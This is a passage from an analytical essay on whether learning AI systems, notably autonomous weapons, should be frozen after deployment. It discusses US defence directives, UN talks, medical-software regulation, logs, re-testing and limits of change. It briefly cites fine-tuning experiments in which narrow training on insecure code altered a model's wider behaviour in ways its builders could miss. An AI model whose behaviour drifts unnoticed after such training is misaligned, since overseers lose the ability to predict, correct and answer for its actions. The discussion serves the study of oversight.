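| 30 days | 0% | 67% |
| 20 days | 0% | 50% |
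| 7 days | 0% | 0% |

Only the ratio of the two numbers matters, so a provider gains as much by testing twice as fast as by updating half as often. Part of this work already has a ten-day target. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Pete Hegseth, the head of the US Department of Defense, signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to get anti-drone systems to troops faster. The memo calls for legal reviews of such weapons within 10 days of the reviewers receiving the information they need. A legal review covers only part of what the tracing condition requires, so a full study would probably take longer.

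The result changes if the provider finishes studying each version before releasing it. Suppose each study takes 30 days. If a new version is ready every 60 days, somebody always understands the version in use, and users get each improvement 30 days later. If a new version is ready every 20 days, a single team cannot keep up, but the provider could add a second team or skip every third version. Either way, the system keeps changing and somebody understands it throughout. The argument from responsibility therefore supports making release wait for study, but it does not require the model to stop changing.

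The formula also treats all days alike, which probably makes immediate release look better than it is. Just after an update, nobody has studied the new version and users still rely on habits they formed with the old one. Bansal and colleagues found that players' earnings dropped at this point.

But waiting can also lead to deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that an intensive care alarm meets 10,000 emergencies a month and misses 1,000 of them. A new version should miss only 970, but if it has a hidden fault it will miss 1,300. Holding it back for a month leads to 30 more missed emergencies if the new version is sound and prevents 300 if it is faulty. If p is the probability of a fault, waiting is better when 300p is greater than 30(1 − p), or when p is above 1 in 11. A provider whose updates rarely go wrong might therefore do less harm by releasing them immediately. The counter-drone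 memo similarly tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system.

If the provider releases a version early and it turns out to be faulty, nobody will have understood the system that caused the harm. Responsibility could still rest on the decision to release, as it does for the company that sold learning lifts. Anyone judging that decision could ask whether 1 in 11 was a fair estimate.

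### What American policy requires when a weapon changes

The case for freezing models is strongest for weapons, because a mistake can kill people. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not mention weapons that learn in use, but its rules on modified weapons would apply to them.

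The directive would have three main effects on a hypothetical drone that hunts for enemy vehicles and retrains its recognition software every night on the images it collected that day.

After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must be tested appropriately to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. The testers have to identify any new states the weapon can enter, and the Pentagon's head of operational testing can order further tests of each one. The directive calls for automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible, so a nightly test is conceivable. But if the drone has to pass before it flies again, it is in effect a fixed system between tests.

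The drone may also need a new approval from senior officials. Three must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ so much from the approved weapon's that it falls outside the scope of the approval. This sets a change envelope, and because the comparison is with the approved weapon, many small changes cannot add up to a large one without triggering a review. But the directive does not specify whether new weights count as a change to the algorithms. An engineer might argue that the drone uses the same algorithm every day and has merely learned something new. If officials accepted this, they might never review the drone again, however much its behaviour changed.

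Finally, the directive requires tests to show, before the weapon goes into use, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that the algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data. A permanent freeze would prevent the changes these rules are meant to make possible.

Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber weapons.

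The directive adopts an ethical principle close to the tracing condition, that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it works. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained and must periodically review the training. But a periodic review does not help the drone's operator if the drone changed last night, and the directive sets no deadline for teaching operators about a change.

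This text may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The stated purpose, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), is "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The 90 days ended on 3 September, but by late September the Pentagon had not published a new version. DefenseScoop adds that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the existing one, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether officials have ever reviewed a weapon that learns.

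### Unpredictable weapons and the UN talks

On 12 May 2021, the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This test does not depend directly on whether the weapon learns. The hypothetical drone would probably fail it on most mornings, but a weapon with a fixed model could also fail if nobody could say what it would attack in a crowded street.

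Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that states in the UN talks in Geneva agree only that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. They add that even governments that want meaningful human control disagree about what it requires.

The talks resumed in early September 2026 over a non-binding text that could lead to a treaty. Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a South Korean newspaper article, relays a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources, who said American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours at the end of the session rewriting the text. According to the report, they removed requirements that AI weapons operate predictably and reliably, that ethics be taken into account, and that a person review targets chosen by AI before an attack. The US State Department,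 the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not answer the newspaper's questions.

None of the reported cuts specifically concerned weapons that learn in use. But predictability would have been the hardest requirement for such weapons to meet, so if the report is accurate, the text now restricts them less. The Washington Post observed that the deleted provisions resembled parts of the American directive. Governments were due to meet again in November to decide whether to begin formal negotiations or work towards a binding treaty.

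### Problems that freezing does not solve

Freezing a model's weights does not stop changes to its memory, its standing instructions or the software around it. A provider that wanted an unchanging system would have to freeze all of these too.

A fixed model would still operate in a changing world. Israel's Harpy NG can circle over an assigned area for up to nine hours and attack enemy radar stations without a person approving each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe it as relatively simple, yet they see a danger that civilians will suddenly come into its path. They argue that someone who knows a weapon's rules may still be unable to predict what it will do in a setting with many unexpected events, such as a city at war. They are much less concerned about Iron Dome, which defends against incoming attacks. The two weapons differ in what they attack and where, not in whether they learn.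 Since the tracing condition covers a system's possible effects in the world, an engineer could know everything about a fixed weapon's software and still not meet the condition.

Freezing a weapon also gives the enemy time to study it. If the enemy discovers that the drone never recognises vehicles under a certain kind of netting, it can cover every vehicle that way, and the drone will miss them until somebody updates it. In civilian use, nobody is usually trying to exploit the model, but its performance can decline as patients or customers change, and a known fault remains for as long as the freeze lasts. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) evidently expected systems to need replacement parts and new versions, since their recommendations for American national security agencies in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* cover maintenance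 and "technical refresh".

Another objection is that a neural network can be opaque even if it never changes, as Matthias observed. The 2023 directive was the first version to require that a weapon's technology be explainable to relevant personnel. In a 2023 commentary for the think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre links this requirement to the spread of deep neural networks, which often have transparency problems.

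A defender of the proposal could reply that tests of behaviour are enough, as they were for the lifts with the five-minute limit. This is a good reply, but the engineer could understand those lifts while the lifts were still learning, which weakens the claim that people can study a system only if it stays the same.

Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen criticised the distinction between locked and adaptive medical software in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (2019). They argued that regulators should focus on whether an algorithm is reliable on new data and treats similar patients alike. A locked algorithm can fail both tests when its patients change, and an adaptive one may pass them. They recommended that regulators put more effort into continuous monitoring and less into specifying changes in advance. Their argument therefore counts against both freezing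 models and relying too heavily on change control plans.

### What defenders of freezing can answer

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, although the Pentagon's guidelines encourage it. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February.

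The best practical argument for freezing is that a frozen system remains the version somebody once tested even if everyone neglects it, whereas a neglected system that keeps learning may become less and less like the tested version. People can neglect a system without deciding to, so a rule that still offers some protection when they forget about it is valuable.

Freezing a model gives incomplete protection, because a neglected system can still become unsafe as its surroundings change. Defenders can answer that freezing at least makes the cause of a failure easier to find. If a frozen drone begins to attack the wrong vehicles, investigators can check its files against the tested version to rule out a change in the model, then look for new camouflage, a damaged camera or a change in the terrain. If the drone retrained every night, they would also have to consider everything it had learned,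 which would depend partly on the same camouflage and terrain.

Defenders of a freeze can also accept that frozen models need repairs, and let people replace a model with a new version after proper study. The freeze would then prohibit only changes that no one had studied and decided to make. This much more reasonable position answers the objection about known faults, but it gives up the claim that deployed models must not change and leaves a requirement to test each version before release.

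People are still responsible for what a model does after it is frozen. An officer who knows that a drone with a frozen model mistakes ambulances for military trucks, and sends it out again, is responsible for what follows. Although the model has not changed, he now knows about an error that the people who approved it did not.

### Weaker demands

Providers and governments could adopt several less drastic rules:

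| Rule | Who understands the version in use | What happens to a known fault |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent freeze | Whoever studied it before release, until its surroundings change | It remains until people withdraw the system |
| Pinned version with logs | The deployer, if it tested that version | The deployer can switch if a better version exists |
| Release only after re-testing | The testers, as far as their tests go | It remains until the new version passes |
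| Approved limits of change | Perhaps nobody, though people know the limits | The provider can repair it at once, within the limits |

Logs are the easiest measure to introduce. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026, Pentagon teams that use AI to write or test software have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. These rules cover software development, not weapons that learn. Similar records would let an investigator establish which version of the drone was flying on a given day, but not whether anyone had understood it.

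A customer that pins a version also depends on the supplier to leave it unchanged. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* explains that the June memorandum addresses this by requiring contracts to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system that national security agencies rely on. In principle, this would prevent silent updates, but it would also prevent the supplier from correcting a dangerous fault unless the government gave it access. The clause protects the government's control over changes but leaves open whether the government will study its own changes.

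That clause appeared during a dispute over who decides how the military may use commercial models. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth insisted that the military be allowed any use the Pentagon considered lawful. A supplier that can neither modify its model nor restrict its use has much less influence over the result, so it is fair to expect the military to take over more of the responsibility for testing the model.

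Re-testing before release satisfies the stricter reading best, because the new version stays out of use until somebody has examined it. Its weak point is deciding which changes need a test. The counter-drone memo bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. That is sensible for a new battery, but with a retrained model, somebody has to judge whether the change is material before the review that would reveal its effects. Training GPT-4o on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples of insecure code would have looked like a small change to how it writes code. A safer rule for AI would be to run a short, broad set of tests after every change and use the results to decide whether a full review is needed.

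Approved limits work well when engineers can state them precisely and enforce them separately from the part that learns. The American directive requires autonomous weapons to finish an attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator. If separate software that never learns enforces the boundary of that area, the drone will stay inside it regardless of what the drone has learned about vehicles. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that people need to be confident that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". A boundary provides that confidence about the area, but it does not determine which vehicles the drone will attack there.

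Engineers could therefore freeze the software that selects targets and let other parts learn, such as those that save fuel or plan routes around bad weather. This works only if the parts are separate models. If one model did both jobs, training it to plan better routes might also change what it attacked, and the fine-tuning experiments suggest that its builders could easily miss the change.

O'Connell and Asaro, as cited by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, instead insist that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. This would prevent a learning weapon from acting entirely on its own conclusions. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person can be present and still lack control, for example if the job is to press a button when a light comes on, or if the person doesn't understand what the system can do. If a drone retrained last night, the operator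 who approves its targets is in the same position as Hatherley's doctor after an update, and she would still need to know how the new version had performed in tests.

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that strict human control of autonomous weapons should be the default because nobody can be certain how the weapons will behave. States could relax this default only by international agreement, for specific weapons and uses in which less control still lets people prevent failures, answer for the result and make the moral decisions.

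The same approach would suit weapons that learn in the field. Target selection would stay frozen between tested versions unless states had agreed on an exception, perhaps for a system that intercepts missiles over the open sea. Such an agreement would be hard to verify. Inspectors could compare a weapon's files before and after a mission, but few armed forces would probably give a rival access to their targeting software, so each state would mostly have to rely on the others' testing.
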